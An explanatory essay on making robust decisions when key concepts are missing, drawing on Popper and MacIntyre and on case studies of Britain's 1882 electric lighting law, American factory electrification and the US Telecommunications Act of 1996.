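# Making robust decisions about a future whose key concepts do not yet exist

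## Deciding before the right concepts exist

Laws, technical standards and public works often last for decades, and later generations judge them by ideas that their makers did not have. A missing concept is an idea that decision-makers lack but that later proves central to judging their decision. They face more than ordinary uncertainty about which of several outcomes will happen, because their list of outcomes is itself incomplete. Philosophers ask what a reasonable person can do about possibilities nobody has thought of, while engineers and policy analysts who work on planning have developed methods for choosing when foresight is poor.

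Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904. Coal was then the most common energy source in Europe, and some people thought importing it was a workable alternative. Iceland's effect on the climate played no part in the decision, but the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson point out in *Beyond Uncertainty* that the decision was arguably right. Hydropower generally does far less harm to the climate than coal, and it now covers about 55% of Iceland's energy consumption, compared with a world average of 6%. Coal covers about 2%, compared with 25% worldwide. The Icelanders of 1904 were unaware of one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower, and if coal had been a little cheaper, they might have chosen it instead.

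### Three kinds of not knowing

Risk is a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes and agree on their probabilities. Someone who throws two dice does not know what will come up, but knows that six of the 36 equally likely combinations add up to seven.

Under deep uncertainty, people can list many possible futures but cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A couple thinking of retiring to a house on the coast can imagine falling house prices, a flood, an illness or their grandchildren moving abroad. They may still disagree about what drives house prices, how likely the flood is, and what a sea view is worth if the family is five hours away.

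Unawareness means not having thought of a possibility at all, as opposed to being unsure whether it is true. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, a person reasons impeccably about careers using a chosen set of features but overlooks how each job would affect her health. They count someone as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. They intend this test to count both absent-mindedness and the complete absence of an idea as unawareness, and they think the line between the two is far from sharp. The difference still affects what anyone can do about it. A friend can remind a job-seeker about her health, but nobody could have been reminded about electrons before the late nineteenth century because no one yet had the concept.

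Their main illustration is a stylised version of a choice that Australia faced in the 1920s, when an invasive cactus, the prickly pear, was spreading. A conservationist can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or go on uprooting it by hand. She draws up this table:

| | The moth eats the cactus | The moth does not eat the cactus |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus eradicated | Cactus thriving, resources wasted |
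| Keep uprooting by hand | Cactus thriving | Cactus thriving |

She can use probabilities to express her uncertainty about which column describes the world. But the table has no column in which the moth itself becomes a pest and eats native plants, and no rows for options such as a targeted chemical. However she divides her confidence between the two columns she has, she gives none to the missing one. The moth did eradicate the cactus in Australia, but some other animals that the country brought in to control pests turned out worse.

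More data helps with the columns already in a table. The standard rule for learning from evidence, Bayes' rule, makes the new probability of a hypothesis proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the evidence:

P(hypothesis | evidence) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(evidence | hypothesis)

Evidence cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that nobody has listed, because the hypothesis has no starting probability to multiply. Suppose a machine tosses a coin so that heads and tails strictly alternate. A gambler who hasn't thought of this possibility considers it equally likely that the coin is fair or that it is weighted to land heads 70% of the time. She watches 100 tosses and counts 50 heads. Each pair of one head and one tail has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the coin is fair and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 if it is weighted, so the evidence favours a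 fair coin by (0.25/0.21)<sup>50</sup>, or about 6,100 to one. Another 100 tosses will make her more confident that the coin is fair, and she will keep betting at even odds on tosses she could predict if she knew they alternated.

She might look at the sequence and see the pattern. Data can prompt a new idea in this way, but she has to come up with the idea herself, because the rule only redistributes confidence among the ideas she already has. Under risk, redistributing confidence is enough, because a long run of throws will reveal the odds of a suspect die, and the remaining luck tends to average out over many bets. Under deep uncertainty, it helps only partly. Observations may eventually show which model was better, but often after the decision is due, and they will not settle how much the couple should care about the sea view.

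### Why nobody can state a new concept in advance

Two philosophers have argued that planners cannot logically foresee really new ideas, even by thinking harder or hiring more imaginative people.

Karl Popper made the earlier argument in a preface signed in July 1957, which appears in *La miseria del historicismo* (Popper, 1972), the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was arguing against historicism, which he defined as the view that the social sciences exist mainly to predict history and can do so by finding its underlying laws or rhythms. He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, that there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics, and that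 the aim of historicism is misconceived.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim about the growth of knowledge. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post on the book, quotes Popper's English wording: if human knowledge grows, then "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Popper found this convincing but did not regard it as a proof. The proof he published elsewhere was meant to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. An attempt to do so reaches its answer only after the event, too late to count as a prediction. Popper extended the result to societies of predictors that forecast one another's findings, so it also applies to a larger or better-staffed committee.

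Popper thought some forecasting was possible. Economists can test a theory by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally, but only, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. Human society is none of these things. Popper concluded that large-scale social planners cannot know everything they are planning for, because part of it is what people will know later.

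Alasdair MacIntyre, who attended Popper's lectures as a student (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*), took up the argument in *After Virtue* (1981). He was attacking the authority of managers and bureaucrats, which he thought rested on a claim to know law-like generalisations about society. He named four sources of unpredictability that no such expertise could remove, listing radical conceptual innovation first.

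MacIntyre gives an example, which he credits to Popper, set in the Old Stone Age. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. Another asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel because he has just invented it. Predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and if the invention is essentially a new concept, saying what it is amounts to inventing it. MacIntyre applied this beyond engineering to quantum mechanics, Athenian tragedy and Luther's doctrine of justification by faith.

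An obvious objection is that people predicted flying machines long before anyone built one. MacIntyre answered that anyone who has the concepts of a bird and a machine can combine them, so a flying machine was new but not radically new. He also distinguished rationally grounded predictions from lucky guesses. Both answers seem fair, but the first narrows the argument's scope considerably, because many inventions combine familiar parts, and it is often hard to tell until afterwards which ones did not.

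MacIntyre's further argument, from mathematics, is weaker. He imagined a program that would pick out some of the unproved formulas that mathematicians will prove within ten years. He argued that it would need a kind of decision procedure that the logician Alonzo Church gave strong reasons to think impossible. But Church's result concerns a procedure that correctly sorts every formula as provable or not. It does not rule out a program that recognises some provable formulas, or one that forecasts fairly well and is sometimes wrong. The argument also concerns formulas that someone can already write down, which makes them open questions rather than missing concepts.

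### What the argument leaves open

Popper and MacIntyre rule out stating the content of a radically new concept before anyone has it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that even this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people do not yet have, then they do not have it now, but this doesn't show whether they will ever gain any. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, without showing that the exam contains such questions.

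This is correct as a point about logic, but it weakens Popper's position less than it might appear to, because his own sentence about tomorrow's knowledge begins with an "if". The conclusion that new concepts will keep arriving comes from the historical record, and the article's author would bet on it too. The distinction is useful to a planner because historical evidence, unlike a logical proof, comes in degrees. MacIntyre himself accepted that historians can explain why discoveries cluster in particular periods. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people learn to recognise the situations in which they are likely to be missing something, and can predict that their awareness will grow without predicting what they will become aware of. Their example is solar radiation management, a proposed technique for countering climate change. Even its proponents admit that its global consequences are beyond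 present science, so someone deciding about it has good reason to expect more surprises than someone resurfacing a road.

People can also describe the purpose of a new idea before anyone has worked it out. Mises Wire notes that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television, in the sense of moving pictures at a distance, without understanding how to make a set. MacIntyre would presumably class television with the flying machine, as a combination of existing ideas. But a description of what a device will do may be all that a decision needs. A legislator could have left room in a radio law for pictures without knowing anything about cathode-ray tubes.

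Sometimes the sign of a missing concept is that the existing ones fit the evidence badly. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Uranus did not follow its calculated orbit. Adams and Le Verrier inferred that there was an unseen planet and worked out where it must be, and Galle found Neptune there. The existing concept of a planet was enough to explain the discrepancy. When Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the calculated one, astronomers looked for another unseen planet, but there was none. The explanation was a new theory of gravity, which Einstein supplied in 1915. For more than fifty years, astronomers had been able to measure the discrepancy to a small fraction of a degree without knowing what would explain it.

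"Nobody could have known" is therefore a weaker defence than it sounds. The Icelanders of 1904 had not heard of the greenhouse effect, but the idea already existed. Scientists had discovered during the previous century that human activity might change the climate, though according to Steele and Stefánsson this became relatively widely known only in the 1970s. The conservationist with the moth knew about pests, insects and native plants but failed to put these ideas together. The arguments of Popper and MacIntyre fully support the defence only when a decision depended on something like the electron before physicists had the concept.

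Even then, the people deciding can partly limit the harm their ignorance causes. Popper advised what he called piecemeal social engineering, which means pursuing one specific goal at a time so that unintended effects show up while people can still correct them. Three terms from later work on planning make this advice more precise. Lock-in occurs when people can no longer change an early choice without unacceptable expense or disruption. Option value is the extra value a choice has because it lets people make a later decision with more knowledge. A robust strategy does acceptably well across many different futures, even if it is best in none.

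### Five questions

One can compare decisions as different as a lighting law and a flood barrier by asking the same questions about each. The conservationist's choice is an example of how to answer them.

1. **What was decided?** She released a breeding insect into the wild.
2. **In which categories?** She sorted the possible results by what happened to the cactus, and by nothing else.
3. **What was missing?** The idea that the cure might become a pest. A missing concept need not count against a decision, as Iceland's dam shows, so the answer should include which way it would have pushed.
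4. **Could anyone have known?** Here yes, with some thought. In other cases the idea existed but had not travelled, or people could have seen a misfit without being able to name its cause, or there was nothing to find.
5. **How costly was it to undo?** She could have stopped uprooting cactus on any afternoon. Nobody can call back a moth that has started to breed.

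## Electricity in Britain's lighting law and America's factories, 1880 to 1930

In 1880 people outside the telegraph industry bought electricity almost entirely for light. Arc lamps, in which a current passes between two carbon rods, suited streets, stations and foundries but were too bright and noisy for ordinary rooms. Several inventors, including Thomas Edison in America and Joseph Swan in Britain, had recently demonstrated incandescent lamps, in which a thin filament glows inside a sealed bulb. These could compete with gas in homes, clubs and restaurants. By 1930 electricity also ran trams and factory machines, and power companies sent it across whole regions. The British politicians who wrote an early electricity law and the American manufacturers who bought the first electric motors had to make expensive decisions before they could see these changes.

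### A law for town lighting

Parliament deliberated for three years before it passed the Electric Lighting Act in August 1882. Gas companies had long exploited their monopolies, and Parliament wanted to stop electricity companies from doing the same, as Kennedy and Delargy (2025) explain in *The False Start*, a history of Britain's early electrical companies.

Parliament assumed when it passed the Act that local authorities would eventually supply electricity themselves. It expected, correctly, that they would hesitate to risk local taxpayers' money on a technology they barely understood, so it allowed private companies to supply a district if the local authority did not. After 21 years the authority could, but did not have to, buy the company out. It would pay only the second-hand value of the equipment, which critics called a "scrap metal" valuation, with nothing extra for a profitable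 business.

The arrangement had option value for the towns, which could let private investors find out whether electric light worked and decide two decades later whether to buy the business. The investors bore the cost, because a town could take over the business they had built and pay only the price of its used machinery.

Local authorities could also reject a company's application without having to supply any electricity themselves. In London they demanded such large deposits that the Edison and Swan companies protested in April 1883 to Joseph Chamberlain, the minister responsible. Chamberlain answered that the deposits kept out speculators with "no knowledge, no ability, and no means". When a larger delegation visited in November 1884, nobody was supplying electricity under the Act. The companies asked for 42 years instead of 21 before a local authority could buy them out, and for a price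 that reflected the value of a working business. Chamberlain began the process of changing the law, and in August 1888 Parliament passed an amendment that granted both requests and reduced the local authorities' power to obstruct.

### Uses the law had no place for

The amendment improved the terms on which a company could light a town, but legislators still in effect classed electricity with gas, as something that a local works makes and sends to lamps in the surrounding streets. (The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the EU AI Act raise a similar difficulty about old categories.)

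A company that sells only light leaves its expensive generators idle for most of the day, so engineers in the United States and Germany looked for daytime customers, a strategy they called building load. Spreading the cost of the equipment over more hours made electricity cheaper, which attracted more customers. Motors used power during the day, and within about a decade they became the fastest-growing use of electricity. Trams were especially good customers. The American engineer Frank Sprague opened the first successful urban system in Richmond, Virginia, in the spring of 1888, a few months before Parliament amended the Act. Most British supply companies formed straight after the amendment sold expensive light to wealthy parts of London.

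Regional supply fitted the law even less well. Alternating current suits long-distance transmission, so a few large stations can serve a wide area cheaply. The engineer Sebastian de Ferranti planned to supply much of London and beyond this way, but in 1889 a government-appointed committee severely restricted the plan. Kennedy and Delargy think that Parliament and the committee had both failed to notice what alternating current could do by then. Even Liverpool's flourishing electricity supply stopped at the city boundary after the city bought it. Newcastle avoided this restriction because a network of related families with influence in local industry and government wanted cheap power and included gifted engineers. Britain did not create a national grid until the 1920s.

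Legislators could have known some of this in 1882. Werner Siemens had built an electric line for Berlin's industrial exhibition of 1879, and his brother William, who ran the family's British business, completed a six-mile electric railway in the north of Ireland in 1883. Neither design would have been safe in a busy street, because pedestrians and horses could have touched the live rail. But anyone who had heard of the Berlin line knew that electricity could move a vehicle as well as light a lamp. Legislators in 1882 more plausibly lacked the concept of regional supply, since alternating current was not yet a practical way to provide it. It was practical by 1888, so ignorance is a much better excuse for the original Act than for the amendment.

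Kennedy and Delargy also think Britain was unlucky to have a single law for the whole country, because American and German localities could make their own rules and copy whatever worked elsewhere. If they are right, local control alone cannot explain Britain's trouble. But the economic historians David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that political changes let American utilities largely escape regulation by town governments, and that this helped them build large regional networks between 1910 and 1920.

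### How much harm the Act did

Historians have often blamed the 1882 Act for Britain's slow start with electricity. Kennedy and Delargy studied the money that electrical companies raised on British stock exchanges and concluded that a financial scandal did more damage.

In 1882, 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million from the British public. About half went to Anglo-American Brush, which held the rights to an American arc-lighting system, and to the companies that bought local licences from it. Edison raised only about £370,000 before 1886. In August, the month the Act passed, Brush's directors paid the licence money to shareholders as a special dividend and awarded themselves a bonus. In December they told shareholders to pay in more cash to cover undisclosed bank loans. The share price collapsed. By the end of 1885 all but one of the licensed companies had gone into liquidation, and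 their shareholders had recovered less than a tenth of their money.

Electrical companies raised only £171,000 in 1883. Equipment makers could no longer afford to improve their products, and customers had become wary of buying them. When large-scale supply finally began in 1888, British companies had to build their systems from whatever equipment they could get.

Firms could also get round the Act by stringing their wires over the roofs. They did not need local authorities' permission to do this, because the authorities' powers under the Act depended on their control of the streets. Arthur Holmes and John Clough Vaudrey, two consulting engineers, started such a business in Liverpool in January 1883 and supplied hotels, theatres and houses from a station in the city centre. The city bought the company in 1896 for £405,000, which gave its shareholders an annual return of 9.3%.

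The buyout clause did investors little harm, though they had feared it. Of the 17 private suppliers that local authorities bought before the First World War, only one, in Winchester, sold against its will. The average annual return, weighted by the amounts invested, was 11.1%, although three companies that sold during liquidation earned nothing.

These returns are weaker evidence about the 1882 terms than they look. At least 12 of the 17 companies formed after Parliament relaxed the Act, two formed before it passed, and the Liverpool company had avoided it. The figures also leave out companies that were never founded because the terms were so bad. New supply companies raised £60,000 in 1886 and £561,000 in 1887, when investors expected the amendment, and Kennedy and Delargy accept that many founders had been waiting for it. Even the Liverpool company sought permission to lay cables under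 the streets once the law changed.

The Act and the Brush dividend came in the same month, so the timing of the fall in investment the next year does not show which mattered more. The weakness of the equipment makers is better evidence for blaming the crash, because the Act regulated only suppliers. However, the Act could also have hurt equipment makers indirectly, since they needed suppliers to sell to.

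The one lasting problem that Kennedy and Delargy blame on the law is that it left electricity to local authorities. The companies had seen at once that the Act's 21-year term was too short and could say what they wanted instead, and Parliament corrected it in six years. Britain took about forty years to correct the size of the supply areas. By the time engineers could show what a regional network would do, towns had begun buying up local ones.

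### Three ways to drive a factory

American manufacturers had to decide what to do with the electric motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the change to electric power using reports by engineers who took part in it.

Before electricity, a factory usually ran on one large steam engine or water wheel. This turned a metal line shaft, typically three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

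Manufacturers first used electric motors as replacement engines. A large motor turned the old line shaft, and the belts and pulleys stayed in place. Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, and reliable motors of more than one horsepower followed in 1885. In 1895 a single motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, was driving 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam some distance upriver, but its machines still had to stand where the shafts could drive them.

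In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding recommended group drive, which meant dividing the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. An early example was General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors served perhaps 40 workshops. Workers could stop one group while the others kept running, and the shafts in different rooms could point in different directions. This let the Keating Wheel Company build a Connecticut factory in 1897 with workshops in six wings at right angles to the main building. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so the savings gave owners little reason to rebuild a factory.

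The next step was to give every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive. It often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, whereas a group motor only had to handle the average. But unit drive got rid of the shafts and belts, so manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, take portable tools to a heavy workpiece and put skylights in the roof. David and Wright add that it made single-storey factories practical, with materials moving through them in a line.

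In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers who had installed electric drive. They often reported that output rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. These manufacturers were enthusiasts, and later measurements suggest smaller gains, but their reports explain why engineers stopped talking mainly about coal.

Group drive remained common through the First World War, and a General Electric engineer was still recommending it for many purposes in 1926. Unit drive became the usual method during the 1920s. Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how output per hour changed as electric motors spread:

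| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

The electric share rose by more than 20 percentage points in each decade. Output per hour rose by 14% in the first decade, 12% in the second and 72% in the third. On average it grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year after. This timing fits the view that the large gains came from unit drive and the new layouts it allowed. If motors had raised output simply by replacing steam engines, more of the benefit should have appeared in the earlier decades.

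Other things changed after 1919 too. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and David and Wright report that after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour more carefully. Devine's longer memorandum, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, also pointed to the rise of large companies run by salaried managers. Economists who have tried to separate these causes attribute between a quarter and a half of American manufacturing's productivity growth in the 1920s to electrification.

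### A missing concept or a sunk cost

The economic historian Paul David suggested in *Computer and Dynamo* that people in 1900 might have said that electric generators were "everywhere but in the economic statistics". One explanation is that manufacturers thought of the motor as a better steam engine, and took a generation to develop the concept of a factory redesigned around it.

Devine found that until the 1890s most manufacturers saw electricity only as a good way to bring power to the factory. In 1893 a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, needed power from a nearby river. Two electrical manufacturers proposed large motors to turn line shafts, although the owners of a new mill had far less reason than most to keep that old arrangement. S. B. Paine, a General Electric salesman, instead proposed 17 smaller motors on the ceiling, each driving a group of machines. The owners accepted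 Paine's bid, even though it was the most expensive.

Engineers argued about unit drive at technical meetings from 1895, and by 1904 most observers believed it would eventually be used for nearly all large tools. Manufacturers therefore lacked the idea for about ten years after the first factory motor, and it took more than twenty more years for most of them to use it.

David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to the fact that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Suppose the labour, fuel and materials for a batch of cloth cost $100 in an old steam mill and $90 in a new electric one, but the electric mill would also have to earn $15 a batch to pay for its building and machines. An owner who already has a steam mill should keep it, because $100 is less than $105. The money already spent on the steam mill is left out because it is a sunk cost,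 which the owner cannot recover. Someone with no mill would have to pay for a building and machines either way, so they should build the electric one, even if they know exactly the same things about electricity as the steam mill's owner.

The steam mill's owner will eventually switch to electricity, because the electric mill becomes cheaper once repairs add more than $5 to the cost of each batch. A legal assumption about who should supply electricity can last until somebody decides to change it, because it doesn't wear out and force a new choice as old machinery does.

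The example also suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. If manufacturers lacked the concept, people building new factories would have kept to the old way, as the first two bidders at Columbia proposed to do. If old buildings and machinery were the obstacle, new factories should have used electricity well before established ones did.

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron 2025) uses state records of 714 cotton mills in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Over that period, the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%, while the share using steam fell from 82% to 17%. New mills adopted electricity first, and after 1915 the great majority started with it. Of the 136 mills that entered after 1919, only 19 did not. Three of those 19 had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

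The same pattern appears between regions. North Carolina's textile industry grew later than New England's, so it had less old plant to protect. In 1929 the state's cotton mills got 77% of their power from purchased electricity, compared with 41% in Massachusetts.

Damron also compared changes at mills that electrified with changes over the same period at mills that did not. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10%, and output relative to labour, machinery and power combined by about 9%. In the example above, gains of roughly this size would not justify scrapping a sound mill. More productive mills were no quicker to electrify than others, which counts against the idea that only the best-run firms understood what electricity could do.

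Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, while those that combined it with steam or water did hardly any better than mills with no electricity. This comparison is less reliable, because better-run mills may have been the ones that switched entirely to electricity. Still, it fits Devine's account, in which adding a motor to an old factory achieves little. Damron inferred that owners had rearranged their machines after finding that extra machinery, night shifts and better cloth could not explain most of the gain, but had no floor plans to confirm this.

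Old plant was one obstacle, but a manufacturer who understood unit drive might also have no power line to connect to or no suitable machine to buy. Damron found that, in other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydropower plant were more likely to electrify than those more than 70 kilometres away. Corporations were also more likely to electrify than individual owners, mainly because they had more capital. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan complained that machine tools needed a complete redesign around the motor, and a 1928 textbook reported only a trend in that direction.

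Even the engineers who promoted electric drive did not foresee all its benefits. At a meeting in 1895, one predicted that small electric cranes would transform the handling of materials, but doubted that anyone present yet grasped how much time they would save. Another, who worked for a company that sold motors, recalled in 1901 that many factories had bought motors on the promise that they would cut coal bills by 20 to 60%. Once the motors were running, the owners found other savings that nobody had promised.

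## The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the internet

In February 1996 the US Congress passed the *Telecommunications Act of 1996*, the first major overhaul of American communications law in more than 60 years. When President Clinton signed it, he promised that "our laws will catch up with our future". Congress had worked on the bill for about a decade and argued mostly about telephones and television. The World Wide Web began to spread only in the last few years of that decade of work.

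### A bargain between existing industries

A court settlement had broken up AT&T, the national telephone monopoly, in 1984. Seven regional "Bell" companies kept their monopolies on local calls, while AT&T, MCI and Sprint competed for long-distance calls. A federal judge decided which new businesses the Bells could enter. Most cable television companies were local monopolies too, and a 1984 statute stopped telephone companies from competing with them.

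Congress wanted these industries to enter one another's markets. *The Political Dynamics of Legislative Reform* (Yoo and Keung, 2022) describes the Act as a political bargain in which each industry gained something it wanted and accepted new competition in return. A Bell company could sell long-distance service in its own region once it had opened its local network to rivals by meeting a 14-item checklist, which included access to telephone poles and listings in the white pages. The Bells also had to lease parts of their networks to rivals at prices based on cost. Telephone companies could now offer television, and cable companies could offer telephone calls.

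The plan for competition in local calls mostly failed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, had to write the leasing rules, and its three most important orders came to 1,575 pages, according to the R Street Institute's *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30, Part 2* (2026). By 2005 the FCC had largely abandoned the rules. Community Networks reports in *Thirty Years Later, the Telecom Act's Legacy Remains Unfinished* (2026) that Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff who led the Act's implementation, still thinks it debatable whether new technology doomed network sharing or the FCC gave up too soon.

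Competition for local calls came instead from mobile phones, which Congress had almost ignored in the Act. Mobile companies also began to sell bundles of minutes for calls to anywhere in the country, so customers stopped buying long distance as a separate service, and the market that the Bells had lobbied for years to enter soon disappeared.

### What Congress wrote about the internet

John Podesta, a law professor who later became Clinton's chief of staff, complained within months that the Act was already out of date. Podesta (1996) wrote in *Unplanned Obsolescence* that, except when it dealt with censorship or with connecting schools and libraries, "Congress simply legislated as if the Net were not there".

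The Act's text largely supports this. The first 46 pages, which contain the main rules on telephone competition, mention the internet once, in a minor exception that let the Bells provide "Internet services over dedicated facilities" to schools without waiting for permission to sell long distance. Even the clause on connecting classrooms refers only to "advanced telecommunications and information services". Congress did name the internet in the part of the Act on indecent material, which also contains Section 230, a rule on liability for what people post online.

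Members of Congress could have known more. By 1995, 16% of American households had more than one telephone line. Podesta thought this surprising growth came from people going online, and correctly predicted that cable and telephone companies would compete to sell faster connections. The advocacy group TechFreedom (2016) reports that Congress rejected a more technology-neutral law that the Clinton administration had proposed in 1993.

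People in Washington, including some inside the government, therefore knew of the idea of a single network for everything. Politics probably explains its absence from the Act better than ignorance does. The bill needed the support of the telephone, cable and broadcasting industries, and their lobbyists were bargaining over the markets they already knew. Congress kept separate rules for broadcasting, telephone and cable companies.

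### Is broadband telecommunications or information?

Congress also wrote two definitions that do not depend on a type of network. A "telecommunications service", such as telephone calling, sends information of the customer's choosing to points the customer chooses, "without change in the form or content", for a fee and "regardless of the facilities used". An "information service", such as an online newspaper, offers the ability to store, process or retrieve information "via telecommunications".

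The difference matters because a company that sells a telecommunications service is a common carrier. It must serve the public on fair terms, as a railway must, and the FCC can regulate its prices. Companies that sell information services are exempt from nearly all of these duties.

The definitions suited the internet of 1996. A customer used an ordinary telephone line to call a company such as America Online, so the telephone company sold the telecommunications and America Online sold the information service. With broadband, one company usually sells the line and the internet access together. Lawyers could then argue either that the company offers telecommunications or that it offers an information service that includes some telecommunications.

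FindLaw's *Internet Infrastructure Issues* describes an early fight over this. Internet providers that relied on telephone lines, including America Online, wanted regulators to make cable companies open their faster lines to competitors. The FCC effectively refused in 2002 by classifying cable broadband as an information service. Brand X, a small California internet provider, challenged the decision. Downes (2005) estimated in *Cure for the Common Carrier* that the case was about the fifteenth in which the Supreme Court had considered what Congress did in the Act.

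Brand X lost in June 2005 by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that a company selling a finished product is not necessarily "offering" each part of it, just as a car dealer offers cars and not engines. Justice Antonin Scalia replied in dissent that a pizzeria with a delivery service does offer delivery, even though customers buy it along with a pizza.

The majority found the word "offering" ambiguous and, without deciding which reading was better, held that judges should accept any reasonable reading by the FCC. This allowed later commissioners to choose the other reading, and they changed the classification three times between 2015 and 2024, each time by three votes to two.

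| Year | Decision | Broadband's category | Effect in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | FCC, on cable broadband | Information service | Cable companies could keep rival internet providers off their lines |
| 2005 | FCC, on telephone-line broadband | Information service | Telephone companies could, after a year, stop selling rivals access to their broadband lines |
| 2015 | FCC | Telecommunications service | Providers could not block or slow lawful content, or charge websites for priority |
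| 2017 | FCC | Information service | The federal bans ended the next year, and California and some other states passed their own |
| 2024 | FCC | Telecommunications service | None, because a court suspended the new rules before they took effect |
| 2025 | Federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit | Information service | The FCC lost the power to impose such bans by reclassifying broadband |

The bans of 2015 are the main part of what Americans call net neutrality. The FCC had tried to impose similar rules without changing broadband's category, but lost in court twice. In the second case, in 2014, the judges held that the FCC could not treat broadband companies as common carriers because it had already decided that they belonged in a different category.

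The 2015 change also affected privacy, in a way that had little to do with net neutrality. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises, but it has no authority over common carriers, so it lost its power over broadband companies when the FCC reclassified broadband. The FCC wrote privacy rules to fill the gap, and Congress cancelled them five months later, as Yoo and Keung explain. The Federal Trade Commission regained its power only when the repeal of net neutrality took effect in 2018.

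In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The Sixth Circuit therefore interpreted the 1996 definitions itself, and ruled in January 2025 that broadband is an information service because it gives customers the ability to retrieve information stored elsewhere. Jamison (2026), in *Congress Takes Up an Old Problem*, concludes that any new net neutrality rules would need explicit instructions from Congress.

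From 2005 to 2024, the FCC could easily reverse its classification of broadband. This flexibility seems to have had little option value, because the later decisions drew on little new knowledge. The commissioners' votes followed party lines, and most of the basic facts about broadband were the same in 2017 as in 2015. Internet companies faced a rule that could change after each presidential election, with little sign that it was improving.

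### Rules that fitted later businesses

Section 230 began as a response to a narrow problem. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, was legally the publisher of its users' messages, partly because it removed some of them. A company could therefore reduce its risk of liability by removing nothing. Senator James Exon wanted to make it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden proposed instead to protect companies from liability for what their users posted, including companies that removed offensive posts. Congress put both proposals in the Act. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in 1997, but Cox and Wyden's protection remained law.

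The protection covers any service that gives many users access to a computer server, whether it uses telephone wires, cable or radio, and whether it is a message board or a video site. Judges could therefore apply it to Facebook and YouTube without a new law. TechFreedom credits Section 230 with making Facebook and Twitter possible, since no company could have checked everything its users wrote. This is plausible but hard to test. The same companies also grew in countries with weaker protection, but they had started under American law.

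Reed Hundt, who chaired the FCC from 1993 to 1997, is more critical in a chapter of *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, edited by Jamison (2026). Hundt thinks policymakers underestimated the long-term effects of Section 230, which let harmful behaviour spread online with too little accountability. If he is right, the broad wording that made the clause last also protected companies from liability for new harms. Congress also gave no agency the power to adjust the clause and set no date for reviewing it.

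In 1996, Congress may well have had no concept of a company that uses software to choose which of millions of posts each person sees. Judges still disagree about whether making that choice counts as publishing someone else's words. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect.

Some authors think the internet did well because Congress said so little about it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute argues in Jamison's volume that Congress aimed most of its regulation at older industries, which left internet companies free to experiment. The internet's technical design also helped, because it let people add new services without asking the network's owners.

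But internet companies also depended on regulation of the telephone companies. Hundt explains that the FCC did not let the Bells charge extra when customers used their local telephone lines to reach an internet provider. As many as 5,000 local internet providers soon appeared, and in December 1996 America Online began to offer unlimited access for $19.95 a month. The Bells owned the only line into most homes, so they could have charged enough to make that price impossible. Hundt is defending his own record, but his argument is sound. Leaving internet providers unregulated would have achieved much less if the Bells had been free to charge them whatever they liked.

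Congress also gave the FCC the power to stop applying a rule to telecommunications companies, called forbearance. The FCC must first find that the rule is not needed to keep prices fair or to protect consumers, and that dropping it is in the public interest. The FCC had tried something similar, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that it lacked the authority.

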